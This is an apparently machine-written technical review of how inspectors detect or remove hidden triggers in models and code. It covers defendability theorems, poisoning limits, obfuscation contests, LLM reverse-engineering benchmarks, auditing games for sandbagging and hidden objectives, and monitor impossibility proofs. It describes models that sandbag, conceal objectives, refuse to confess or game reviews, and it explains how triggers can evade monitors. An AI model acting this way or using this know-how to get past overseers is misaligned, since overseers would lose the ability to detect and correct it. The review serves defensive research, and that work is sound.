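An inspector can detect triggers in a decision tree by looking at how the tree reached its answer. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches on its value, and ends at a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues proved that if inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the inspector only needs to follow the given input to its leaf and measure the leaf's depth, because an unusually deep leaf indicates a trigger. This takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no other examples.

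Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2^−60. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth j in the clean tree and depth k in the altered one, the two paths together test at most j + k bits. The trees give different outputs on every input that matches the trigger in those bits. These inputs make up at least a 2^−(j+k) fraction of all inputs, and that fraction can be at most 2^−60. So j + k must be at least 60, and at least one of the two leaves must be at depth 30 or more.

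A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2^−30. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the input reaches one of them with probability at most about 10^−6. An inspector who flags every leaf at depth 30 or more will therefore miss a trigger at most about once in a million times, and will raise a false alarm on a clean tree no more often.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense because it uses the internal steps that produce the output. Such a defense might also work against deceptive alignment if it could detect the mechanism a model uses to infer whether it is in training. However, they have few other examples of mechanistic defenses, and the idea is harder to apply to Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND, OR and NOT.

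Checking whether a formula gives some gate an unusual combination of inputs can fail to detect a trigger. A formula credited to Thomas Read defeats this check. It differs from a much simpler formula on a single input, yet on random inputs, each of its gates receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The same function can be written more directly, as a formula with a part that outputs 1 on only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs. For n = 64, an inspector would notice immediately if that part ever output 1. The inspector might therefore have to rewrite a formula before checking it, and nobody has given a general method for doing so.

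This leaves open whether efficient inspectors can defend polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, which can compute the same functions as polynomial-size formulas. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing cube roots modulo a large number with unknown factors is hard. If inspectors can defend them, they would be the first natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues called finding such a class a central challenge. No answer for these circuits appears to have been published by December 2026.

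### Removing a trigger without finding it

An inspector who can't detect a trigger may still be able to remove its effect. Suppose a model is meant to compute the XOR of some fixed set of its input bits, but gives the wrong output on up to 1 percent of inputs, including a trigger x*. To find the right output for x*, the inspector picks a random string r, runs the model on r and on x* XOR r, and XORs the two outputs. The result is correct if both outputs are correct. Each of the two inputs is uniformly random on its own, so the model gets each wrong with probability at most 1 percent, and the result is correct at least 98 percent of the time. If the inspector repeats this eleven times with a new random r each time, the majority result is wrong with probability at most about 3 in 100 million.

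The inspector never runs the model on x* except by accident, and doesn't need to know whether x* is a trigger. Computer scientists developed this kind of self-correction in the 1980s for programs with ordinary errors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applied it to machine learning models with deliberately hidden triggers. The paper compares it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

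The guarantee is that the designer has almost no influence on the final model. The model can still make mistakes, but the designer cannot choose which inputs it gets wrong. Formally, each task must have a fixed distribution of clean models that does not depend on the model the designer supplies, such as the distribution honest training would produce. If the supplied model is accurate enough on average, the output of the cleaning procedure must follow almost exactly this distribution. In the strongest version, the difference between the two distributions is negligible even to someone with unlimited computing time.

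They achieve this version for functions that are close to "Fourier-heavy". Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of XORs of subsets of those bits, if we write the two bit values as 1 and −1. A function is Fourier-heavy if none of its nonzero weights is very small. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy. For a tree of depth 10 on 1,024 input bits, every nonzero weight has a size of at least 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

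Each weight is an average over all inputs, so a designer who changes the output on one input in a million can move that weight by at most 0.000002. The inspector can run a known algorithm on the supplied model to find which subsets have large weights, and the designer's changes are too small to affect the result. The inspector then estimates the weights from fresh, trustworthy data instead of taking them from the model. This takes far fewer steps than learning from scratch, which takes the standard algorithm about n^(log n) steps, or 2^100 when n = 1,024.

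For functions on real numbers, the procedure corrects one prediction at a time. If the true labels are close to a linear function, the inspector draws random points on a line through the input of interest, runs the model on them, and extrapolates linearly from the outputs to that input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad outputs. Each point, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over the whole range of inputs. Points chosen evenly along the line don't meet this requirement. On a line from the center of a 100-dimensional ball to its surface, about half of them would fall within half the radius, a region that contains only 2^−100 of the ball's volume and that the designer could have corrupted.

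The number of runs this takes does not depend on the number of input variables, n, and it needs no new data. But it magnifies the model's errors. To guarantee a prediction within δ, the basic method needs the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 100 variables, a prediction within 1 unit requires accuracy to within 0.0005 on most inputs. The designer can still choose where the prediction falls within the allowed margin. A refined method prevents the designer from biasing the average prediction, if the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious.

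Goldwasser and colleagues extended the basic method to polynomials of degree d in n variables, for which errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d. With 100 variables and degree 3, that factor is about 700 million, even ignoring constants.

In the game, the designer chooses the distribution of inputs and the trigger is random, whereas these results let the designer choose the trigger but not the true data. They also require the inspector to know what general kind of function fits the data, and the constructions described above require uniformly distributed inputs. The inspector can check the supplied model's average accuracy with a modest number of trustworthy examples, but often has to assume that the data has the right structure.

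Language does not obviously have such structure. Alam and Saalmann (2026) list this as an open question in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on a lecture by Neekon Vafa, who worked on the removal results. They ask whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way", which would mean that someone could find the right answer to any prompt by combining a model's answers to random prompts. Nobody has a general way to do this for the requests people send to an agent.

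Another method, randomized smoothing, makes weaker assumptions about the data. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common output. This can remove a trigger that works by changing an input slightly, because most of the noisy copies won't activate it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyzed this defense and found that it depends on knowing how large the designer's changes can be. A designer who knows the type and amount of noise can prepare a trigger that survives it. The designer can also make the model give wrong outputs for all inputs near a particular target, so that it gets most of the noisy copies wrong too.

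### Triggers that come only from training data

Alam and Saalmann also describe how to keep some triggers out of a model. A designer could use cryptography to prove that they trained the model by an agreed procedure, with randomness from someone the inspector trusts. These proofs currently require a lot of computation for large models, and a designer who follows the procedure can still choose bad training data. Many known attacks on language models use such data, adding examples that teach the model to respond in a particular way whenever a trigger is present.

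Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that training data alone cannot give the designer the kind of advantage that cryptography provides. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The theorem applies if V affects training only through the examples' labels, and the inputs, the network and the training procedure's random choices carry no other information about V. The designer may choose the input distribution, but it must be the same in training as when the designer later judges success.

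Suppose training succeeds, so that the model gives the special response to most new triggers and rarely to anything else. Anyone can then predict V(x) by checking whether the model gives that response to x, so training is a way to learn V from labeled examples. An inspector with as many labeled examples as the designer used could run the same procedure and learn V about equally well. If V is too hard to learn, the designer cannot teach it to the model this way.

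A secret key does not help the designer. If the key is part of the input or the agent's instructions, the inspector can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have come from the labels, so the same argument applies.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the other, the rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results modulo 1,024, and checked whether the total was at least 512. Recovering this second kind of rule is related to the LWE problem. The inspector received the same number of labeled examples as the designer and trained the same base model to answer whether a list was a trigger. In both versions, half of all lists were triggers, so guessing would be right half the time.

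| Secret rule | Designer's accuracy on new inputs | Inspector's accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

These figures are for the largest training sets, with 10,000 trigger examples. For the rule with sixteen weights, the designers' models were right on 82 to 87 percent of their training examples, but they had memorized those examples without learning the rule. Although both rules were secret, only the one that was easy to learn worked as a trigger.

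In a second experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a set of one to ten strings. As the sets grew, the designer and the inspector both needed more examples. Their typical numbers were the same or one step apart on a scale from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. Three attacks from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results, with accuracies of 86, 79 and 90 percent respectively for the designers and 84, 80 and 88 percent for the inspectors.

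Kaneko's theorem does not contradict the theorem that polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, because that theorem lets the designer write the altered function directly, while Kaneko's requires the designer to get a training procedure to learn it. Kaneko's theorem does not apply to a machine that writes a model's weights itself, controls the randomness of training or sends inputs to an outside service. It also does not apply to a designer who optimizes the training inputs to carry information about a secret key. The 2022 undetectability theorems use channels of this kind.

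The inspector also needs labeled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. In the experiment with secret positions, triggers were as common as other inputs, but an inspector who has only ordinary inputs might never see a trigger that is a rare phrase. Kaneko tried replacing the true labels with ones the inspector could get from the altered model, using an existing tool to propose likely triggers and checking how the model responded. These labels worked as well as the true ones for one or two strings, but three to eight strings required somewhat more examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.

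Even when the reconstruction succeeds, the inspector gets a second trained network that recognizes triggers. This network can screen the agent's inputs, but its weights may be as hard to read as the agent's.

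## How attempts to hide and to read real programs have turned out

General-purpose obfuscators with security proofs are far too slow for practical use, so people who hide things in working software mostly use tricks that look hard to undo but have no such proof. Contests and experiments have measured how long these tricks hold up against attack, and how well people and language models can read programs and models with something hidden inside.

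### Contests over a hidden key

White-box cryptography is meant to protect a secret key inside a program from an attacker who holds the program and can run, stop or alter it. Companies use it for copy protection, pay television and mobile payments. According to the organizers of WhibOx, a series of public contests, some companies prefer home-made designs whose security depends on keeping the techniques secret. The contests let designers submit such programs without explaining them, and anyone may try to extract the keys.

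In the 2021 round, each entry was the C source code of a program that signs messages with ECDSA, a standard signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The designer chose the signing key and had to hide it in the code. The WhibOx organizers published each program as soon as they had verified it, and attackers could work on it until September 11. Ledger, a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, reports that attackers broke all 97 entries. None lasted more than two days. The other rounds went little better for the designers:

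| Year | Scheme | Entries | Unbroken when the contest ended | Longest survival |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 0 | 2 days |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | 0 | almost 5 days |

In 2024, the WhibOx scoreboard credits a single team with 46 breaks.

ECDSA is especially hard to protect because the key is not the only secret. Each signature also uses a secret number k, called a nonce. If h is a digest of the message, d is the key and r is a public number computed from k, the signature contains a number s for which

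s·k = h + r·d,

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. If a program ever signs two messages with the same k, subtracting one equation from the other removes d and reveals k, and k then reveals d. Suppose the prime is 101, r is 10, the digests are 40 and 60, and the values of s are 53 and 27. Then 26k = −20, so k = 7, and the first equation gives d = 23. Someone who can alter the program can try to make it repeat a nonce, so the designer has to protect every step that produces k as well as the key.

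These results are good evidence against claims to have hidden a key with home-made tricks, but much weaker evidence about whether a trigger can be hidden. A signing program uses its key every time it runs, so attackers can observe the key's effect on any message they choose. They also know what they are looking for and can use the public key to check immediately whether they have found it. An inspector looking for a trigger doesn't know whether one exists, and the relevant code may have no visible effect in any test.

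A program can also check for a trigger without storing it, by using a one-way function as login systems do with passwords. An inspector could then understand every line of the program, including the check, and still not find the trigger.

### How well language models read programs

Most measurements of how well machines read programs use compiled ones, called binaries. Compilation turns source code into instructions for a processor and discards most of the names and structure that help people read it, so a binary is harder to understand than its source code even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

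By late 2026, the best models could read small binaries about as well as skilled people. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two programs that human analysts had already studied, one with its own network protocol and one that managed encrypted files. The models could inspect the code but not run it, and an automated grader checked their reports for seven facts about each program. Statistical analysis ruled out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were more than one point worse than the top human group on either program. The other six models were less consistent.

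The strongest models fetched large parts of the program and rarely went back to code they had already seen. That becomes difficult when a program doesn't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9 to 39.1 percent, depending on the type of program, were too long for a million-token window.

Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICALL-BENCH*, tested whether models can follow connections across larger programs. They compiled each of 50 real programs, averaging about 75,000 lines of code, in two ways. The models had to work out where "indirect calls" lead, meaning places where a program decides only while running which function to use next. A model passed a program if it listed every destination in the answer key and avoided certain known wrong answers. Claude Opus 5 passed 81 percent, GPT-5.6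 Sol 72 percent and the weakest of the five models 23 percent.

The real pass rates may be lower, because the answer key comes mainly from running each program for 24 hours on automatically generated inputs. If a program makes a call only in response to a trigger, those runs would almost certainly miss it, and a model that also missed it could still pass.

### Deliberately disguised code

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task that resembles a search for a trigger. Each of its 432 programs encrypts the user's input and accepts it only if the result matches a stored value. GPT-5.4, the best of eight models, found the accepted input in 59 percent of the programs when it had three attempts at each.

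The hardest versions disguise the constants that identify well-known encryption algorithms. A standard tool that searches for these constants recognized 20 of 48 algorithms before the change and one after it. The models' scores fell more gradually. On a 100-point scale that gave credit for partial progress, GPT-5.4 averaged 64 across all versions, while a team of three human experts averaged 92 on the hardest ones alone. The experts had up to two hours per program, and the models could take at most 30 steps.

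An expert can solve these puzzles because each program contains, or can reconstruct, the key that decrypts it. If a designer used a one-way function instead of encryption, the reader would have no key to find. The benchmark therefore measures how well models read disguised code, but not whether they could find a trigger protected by a hard mathematical problem.

Disguises become more effective when designers combine them. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) applied combinations of six common techniques to 2,092 programs and asked models to restore readable code. At the sixth level of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 63 percent for preserving the program's meaning, compared with 58 percent for a system trained for this task. The score measures how similar the restored code is to the original, not how many programs worked correctly. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and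 current ones would probably do better. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) uses a stricter test for JavaScript, running the restored programs to see whether they still behave correctly.

Even simple changes to a program can mislead a language model about what the program does. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Java programs. The models were less accurate after changes that left the output the same, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs.

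### Rare behavior that disappears in translation

Inspectors often read a binary through a decompiler, which translates it back into something like source code. Traditional decompilers leave visible placeholders where they can't recover something. Language models produce cleaner code, but they may fill those gaps with plausible guesses.

Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, compared translated functions with the originals on large sets of automatically generated inputs. Of 12,133 translations that passed every test in the existing benchmarks, 4.9 percent gave a different result from the original on at least one other input. This is a minimum, since further inputs could reveal more differences.

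One of the functions converts a position number into coordinates on a grid whose columns are six units wide, except that the last column may be narrower. None of the ten supplied tests reaches the last column. A translation by the system SK2Decompile passed all ten but mishandled that column. For position 100 on a grid 16 units wide and 8 high, the original returns (12, 6) and the translation returns (8, −2). The translation was wrong on 30 of 100 generated inputs.

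Decompilation can also remove security flaws from the code an inspector reads. Liu and colleagues decompiled 287 functions with known vulnerabilities and ran the results on inputs that crash the originals. In 25 cases, the output of LLM4Decompile, a model that rewrites the output of the traditional decompiler Ghidra, no longer crashed. Ghidra's own output never lost a crash, but only 30 percent of it compiled, compared with 64 percent for LLM4Decompile. An inspector who read only LLM4Decompile's version could approve a program that still has the flaw.

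Nobody had tried to hide these flaws, and a designer who knew which decompiler an inspector used might be able to make such losses more likely. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested translation on 45,000 samples and found that it also worked less well on code that was heavily optimized, compiled for some processors used in small devices, or written in languages other than C.

### Searching for planted backdoors

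In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to an inspector's job. They added backdoors to open-source server programs and asked AI models to find the malicious function in the compiled versions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 49 percent of the time, even though the researchers had made little effort to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person could spot them fairly easily.

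In one failure, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran a command. It concluded that this was probably a normal feature of the program and didn't check where the command came from. In fact, anyone who could send the server a certain kind of network message could choose the command.

Models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28 percent of the time. If one program in 1,000 had a backdoor, a tool that detected 49 percent of backdoors and wrongly flagged 28 percent of clean programs would raise about 570 false alarms for every backdoor it found. Some models raised far fewer false alarms. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists a version of GPT-5.2-Codex that found 46 percent of the backdoors and raised no false alarms on the clean programs in the test. The list includes only models up to early 2026, so it probably understates what current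 models can do. Higher scores would still not show how well a model could find a backdoor that someone had seriously tried to hide.

### Searching for hidden objectives in trained models

A trained model's weights don't have lines of code that an inspector can follow. Researchers therefore test inspection methods by training a hidden behavior into a model and asking people or automated agents to find it without telling them what it is.

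Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* used a model trained to exploit flaws in how its developers rewarded it and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the objective. The 2025 study did not include harmless models built to cause false alarms, so it could not measure how often the teams would have wrongly concluded that a harmless model had a hidden objective.

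In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one group prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they deliberately performed below their ability on tests, unless their input contained a particular cue. The other three were harmless, though some had distracting habits, such as switching languages. A second group of three or four people received the weights of all five models, but no training data or information about how the first group had made them.

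They spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. For each model, they estimated the probability that it was sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | Estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
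| Oak | Sandbagged on one type of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training, they judged only Oak correctly and recommended Cedar as the only model fit for deployment. Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked unintentional. With training, they judged Cedar and Maple correctly but reversed their correct verdict on Oak. Coin flips would get two or three of the five right on average.

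Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. The investigators ran out of time to try this on the task where Oak sandbagged, but later analysis suggested it would have exposed Oak. Training on an example sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, as in the theoretical work on removing triggers without finding them. Unlike the methods in that work, this training comes with no guarantee, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it might fail on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

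With one team of investigators and so few models, the experiment can't give a reliable detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues used automated investigators to get a larger sample. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

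When the agent could only chat with a model, it succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58 percent. With this tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity were less successful, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

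Access to the weights can still help. In one set of runs, a tool that breaks internal activity into interpretable features helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 by chat alone. In other runs, the tool pointed to the right subject, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion or none. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

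How the model was trained mattered as much as the tools. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3 percent for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It was 22.2 percent for models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For the second group, no tool improved on chatting with the model by more than 2.1 percentage points. Investigators didn't have the training data in either experiment, so the results don't show how much it would have helped.

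A newer method also trains the model under investigation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a small amount of training on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behavior, even when the investigator doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings, but its developers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

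Planted behaviors may be easier to find than ones that arise during ordinary training, because training a model on one narrow behavior tends to leave recognizable traces. These experiments also did not use the cryptographic methods behind the undetectability theorems. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses an audit that finds half of all planted objectives and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

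0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 percent.

This calculation assumes that the audit is as good at finding a real hidden objective as a planted one. If the designer used a method that the audit cannot detect, the chance is still 10 percent. The inspector could not determine which figure is right by finding more planted objectives.

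## What the results mean for reviewing agent specifications written by machines

In the cryptographic setting, the designer chooses the program and the reader must work out from the code alone what it hides. A reviewer who must approve an agent specification has more power, because they can decide which languages and formats to accept, refuse a design they don't understand, ask how the designer made it, and rebuild it themselves.

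Mozilla uses all these powers when it reviews Firefox extensions. Its *Add-on Policies* ban obfuscated code and code that hides its purpose. Developers who submit machine-generated code must supply the original source and instructions for reproducing the build. Reviewers can ask them to rewrite parts that are too hard to review, and Mozilla rejects or blocks an extension if the developer doesn't supply the source.

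A reviewer's power to refuse designs matters even when an undetectability theorem applies. Suppose that one in 1,000 designs has a trigger, that each clean design is worth $1,000 to the reviewer, and that a design with a trigger does $10 million of damage. Approving all 1,000 would gain $999,000 and lose $10 million, so a reviewer who can't tell them apart should refuse them all. If the damage were only $100,000, the reviewer should approve them all. Inspection can't improve on either decision, which depends on the value of a clean design, the damage a trigger does, and how often designers plant triggers. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often machine designers plant them.

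### Refusing designs that nobody can read

Refusal works best against visible disguises, such as the large matrices that a compute-and-compare obfuscator leaves in the code. The reviewer can ask for a version without the matrices and doesn't need to prove that they hide a trigger.

Mozilla's *Source code submission* guidelines define code as obfuscated if someone has transformed it intending to make it hard for a human to understand. Intention is difficult to judge when the designer is a machine, which may write confusing code without trying to hide anything. A more useful test is whether the reviewer can explain what each part does. This test will exclude some harmless designs, including fast programs that are hard to follow. Mozilla limits such exclusions by accepting compressed or machine-generated code if reviewers can read the original source.

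Readable code can still hide a trigger by using a one-way function to check for a secret input. Refusing every comparison with an unexplained stored value would rule out some that useful agents need, such as those that verify the signature on a software update. A reviewer could instead require designers to use a standard library for such checks, and then examine what each successful check allows. It is normal for a check to allow the installation of a signed update, but a check that allows the agent's instructions to be replaced needs a good explanation.

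Refusing every design that can't be read fails for neural networks, whose weights are hard to read even when nobody has disguised them. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes most trained networks as still largely obfuscated to the people trying to understand them. A reviewer who followed this rule would have to refuse every agent built on a language model.

One compromise is to accept weights only from a supplier the designer does not control, and to require the designer's own contribution to be readable code and prompts. The designer then can't alter the weights, though the supplier's model may have its own problems. The prompts also need testing, because a reviewer can understand every sentence of a prompt without knowing how the model will respond to it.

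### Restricting designs to forms that a reviewer can check

A reviewer could accept only designs from a class with a known method of checking. The class has to restrict the form of the design, not just the amount of computation, because even TC0 circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, and comparing the input to one secret value is simpler still. For example, a reviewer can find every trigger in a read-once branching program. In a small decision tree with uniformly random inputs, a reviewer can recognize a random trigger by the depth of the leaf it reaches.

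These forms exclude many useful programs. For example, a circuit can determine whether an odd number of its 20 input bits are 1 using 19 XORs, or 76 ordinary gates. A decision tree has to test all 20 bits on every path, so it needs 2^20 leaves, or about a million. Nobody knows how to write a capable language model as a small decision tree. Logical formulas are much more flexible, but nobody knows whether an efficient reviewer can always recognize a random trigger in them.

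Restricting the inputs can be more practical than restricting the program. If an agent receives only the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, it has about a million possible inputs. At 1,000 tests per second, a reviewer could try them all in less than 18 minutes and rule out a hidden trigger, even if the agent contains an unreadable neural network. This works only if the agent always responds to the same input in the same way, so it can't have a memory, a clock or a connection to an outside service. It also can't do tasks that need more input, such as reading email.

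Another option is to let an unreadable model propose actions and have a short, readable program decide which ones to allow. Suppose the program permits a payment only if it goes to one of 40 approved suppliers and keeps the day's total below $2,000. A reviewer can verify that no trigger in the model will cause a loss of $2,000 or more in one day, as long as the model has no other way to make payments. A trigger could still cause the model to send $1,999 to the wrong approved supplier. This method limits the damage only when someone can state the limit precisely, which is easier for payments than for advice.

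### Asking how the designer made the design

Knowing how a designer made a program can expose a trigger that nobody could find in the finished program. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient inspectors cannot defend general circuits, but the original key used in their proof would expose the trigger.

The designer might supply a false key, but in this case the reviewer could easily check it. A wrong key for a pseudorandom function would match the program on only about half of all inputs, so its chance of matching on all 20 of 20 random inputs is about one in a million. The key is a short string for a known function, which leaves the designer no room to add an exception for the trigger.

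Christiano and colleagues suggest that the same approach might work for deceptive alignment, because the people who train a model can observe the whole process, including the data. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* proposes a version of their game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation. This might make it feasible to detect a trigger when it arrives, even in the worst case, but the idea is still a research proposal.

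Most records are harder to check than a key. A reviewer of ordinary software can rebuild the program from its source and see whether the result matches. Mozilla's reviewers do this in an environment specified down to the tools' version numbers, and warn that they may reject an extension if their build doesn't match the developer's. A match means the reviewer can read the source instead of the finished program. But it doesn't show why the designer wrote the source that way, and a machine's written account of its reasons could omit the most important one.

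Rebuilding a large model requires repeating its training, which can cost as much as the original run. Even then, a designer could have chosen the data or the random numbers to produce a hidden behavior. A reviewer can use the record to close off the routes that Kaneko's theorem does not cover. They could supply the random numbers, choose where the training inputs come from, verify that the agreed procedure produced the weights, and block outside calls. Information about a trigger could then reach the model only through the labels on training examples, so the theorem would apply. The theorem also covers preference data, where people or machines mark the better of two answers. The labeled triggers that the reviewer needs might come from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior or from an investigation after something goes wrong.

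A complete and accurate record doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will notice harmful data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a deliberately one-sided stress test at Anthropic, which found that machine-written training data could pass screening and still make a small research model misaligned. Reviewers therefore need to test the trained model as well as screen its data.

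Machines are also starting to design the training methods that such a record would describe. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search the literature, propose a method for fixing one alignment failure, and train a model with it for about 30 minutes. The paper mentions that a method could include a step, such as secretly using benchmark data, that gets past the automated review done before the method runs. Its benchmark scores would then be a poor measure of how well it works. A reviewer who relies on such scores should use test questions that the designer has never had access to.

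A record is more trustworthy if someone other than the designer keeps it during the work. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting misalignment from training data, cites a July 2026 call by the safety organization Apollo Research for third-party assessments of training runs. Assessors would also need a way to find the important parts of an enormous record. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) investigates whether harmful answers and the training examples behind them push a model's weights in similar directions. If they do, a reviewer could start with a bad answer and search the data for its cause.

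### Rebuilding the design instead of judging it

A reviewer can sometimes remove a trigger without finding out whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to decide which returns human auditors should examine. The supplier could secretly ensure that the model never flags certain people. The authority could guard against this without looking for their names, by using the supplied model to produce a new one that the supplier has almost no influence over.

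This approach requires no trust in the supplier, but the authority has to assume that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear one. It also needs on the order of 10,000 correctly labeled returns to estimate the supplied model's error rate to within about one percentage point.

Rebuilding must also take less work than training a new model, or the authority might as well discard the supplier's model. This depends on the pattern, because if the correct answer on one return were unrelated to the answers on others, querying the model about other returns would not help the authority correct a corrupted answer. Nobody knows of a suitable pattern in the decisions of a general-purpose agent.

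For ordinary code, the reviewer could ask a different designer to write the program again from its requirements, and run only the new version. The old trigger would not carry over unless it was in the requirements, but neither would any useful behavior missing from them. Rewriting takes about as much work as writing the program the first time. Translating the old code takes less work but is less reliable. The language-model decompilers that Liu and colleagues tested sometimes lost rare behavior by accident, but a reviewer can't count on that to remove a trigger.

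If the new designer is another copy of the machine that wrote the original, it may repeat the same bad behavior. Using a different system makes this less likely. The reviewer could also run both versions and investigate whenever their outputs differ. This works well for decisions such as approving a loan, but less well for written reports, because two agents will use different words even when both are working properly.

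Smoothing an agent's inputs, for example by paraphrasing every message before the agent reads it, is another way to reduce the designer's control. Paraphrasing would probably destroy a trigger that depended on exact wording, but it might not work against a more robust one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) connects this problem to watermarks, which are hidden marks in generated text that identify the model that wrote it. If a suitable watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then for some models there are harmful prompts that still work after any efficient filter makes edits of that class. Fully provable watermarks that survive realistic editing don't yet exist, so the theorem doesn't show which kinds of paraphrasing would fail today.

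### Watching the agent while it runs

A monitor that screens every input for triggers would usually have to be faster than the agent to be practical. Ball and colleagues proved that for some language models, no such monitor can work. Their theorem covers monitors that can be trained by querying the model but can't use its weights when they run, and that must accept most harmless prompts.

For some models, harmful prompts exist that look harmless to any monitor that runs much faster than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. If the model spends a minute on a prompt and the monitor spends a second, the monitor may not have time to discover what the model will find. In related theorems, the monitor fails even with any polynomial amount of time, but these theorems require the model and the person sending the prompts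 to cooperate through secret or public keys.

Checking the agent's output is easy if harm is easy to recognize, as with a payment above a fixed limit. Ball and colleagues consider a harder case, a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They prove that when harm is hard to judge, an efficient monitor may be unable to tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the monitor runs longer than the model.

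Ball and colleagues use these results to criticize a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to monitor agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues accept that the monitor must be as capable as the agent it oversees. Ball and colleagues reply that people might then just as well use the trusted monitor and leave out the untrusted agent. Their objection is strongest if checking an action is as hard as choosing it, but checking is often easier. For example, verifying the factors of a large number takes one multiplication, while finding them can take far longer.

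A monitor that can see inside the model escapes these theorems about prompts. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation (2026)* analyzes probes, which examine a model's internal activity for signs that a hidden condition holds. It measures a probe's quality as

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of triggers it catches and specificity is the share of other inputs it correctly passes. A probe with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent has γ = 0.89, compared with 0 for guessing. However, if one input in a million is a trigger, this probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger that arrives. The reviewer would need a cheap second check, or would have to accept that the agent often stops for no reason.

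Access to an agent's internals also doesn't guarantee that a good probe exists. Christiano and colleagues' result for general circuits applies to inspectors who have both the full code and the trigger.

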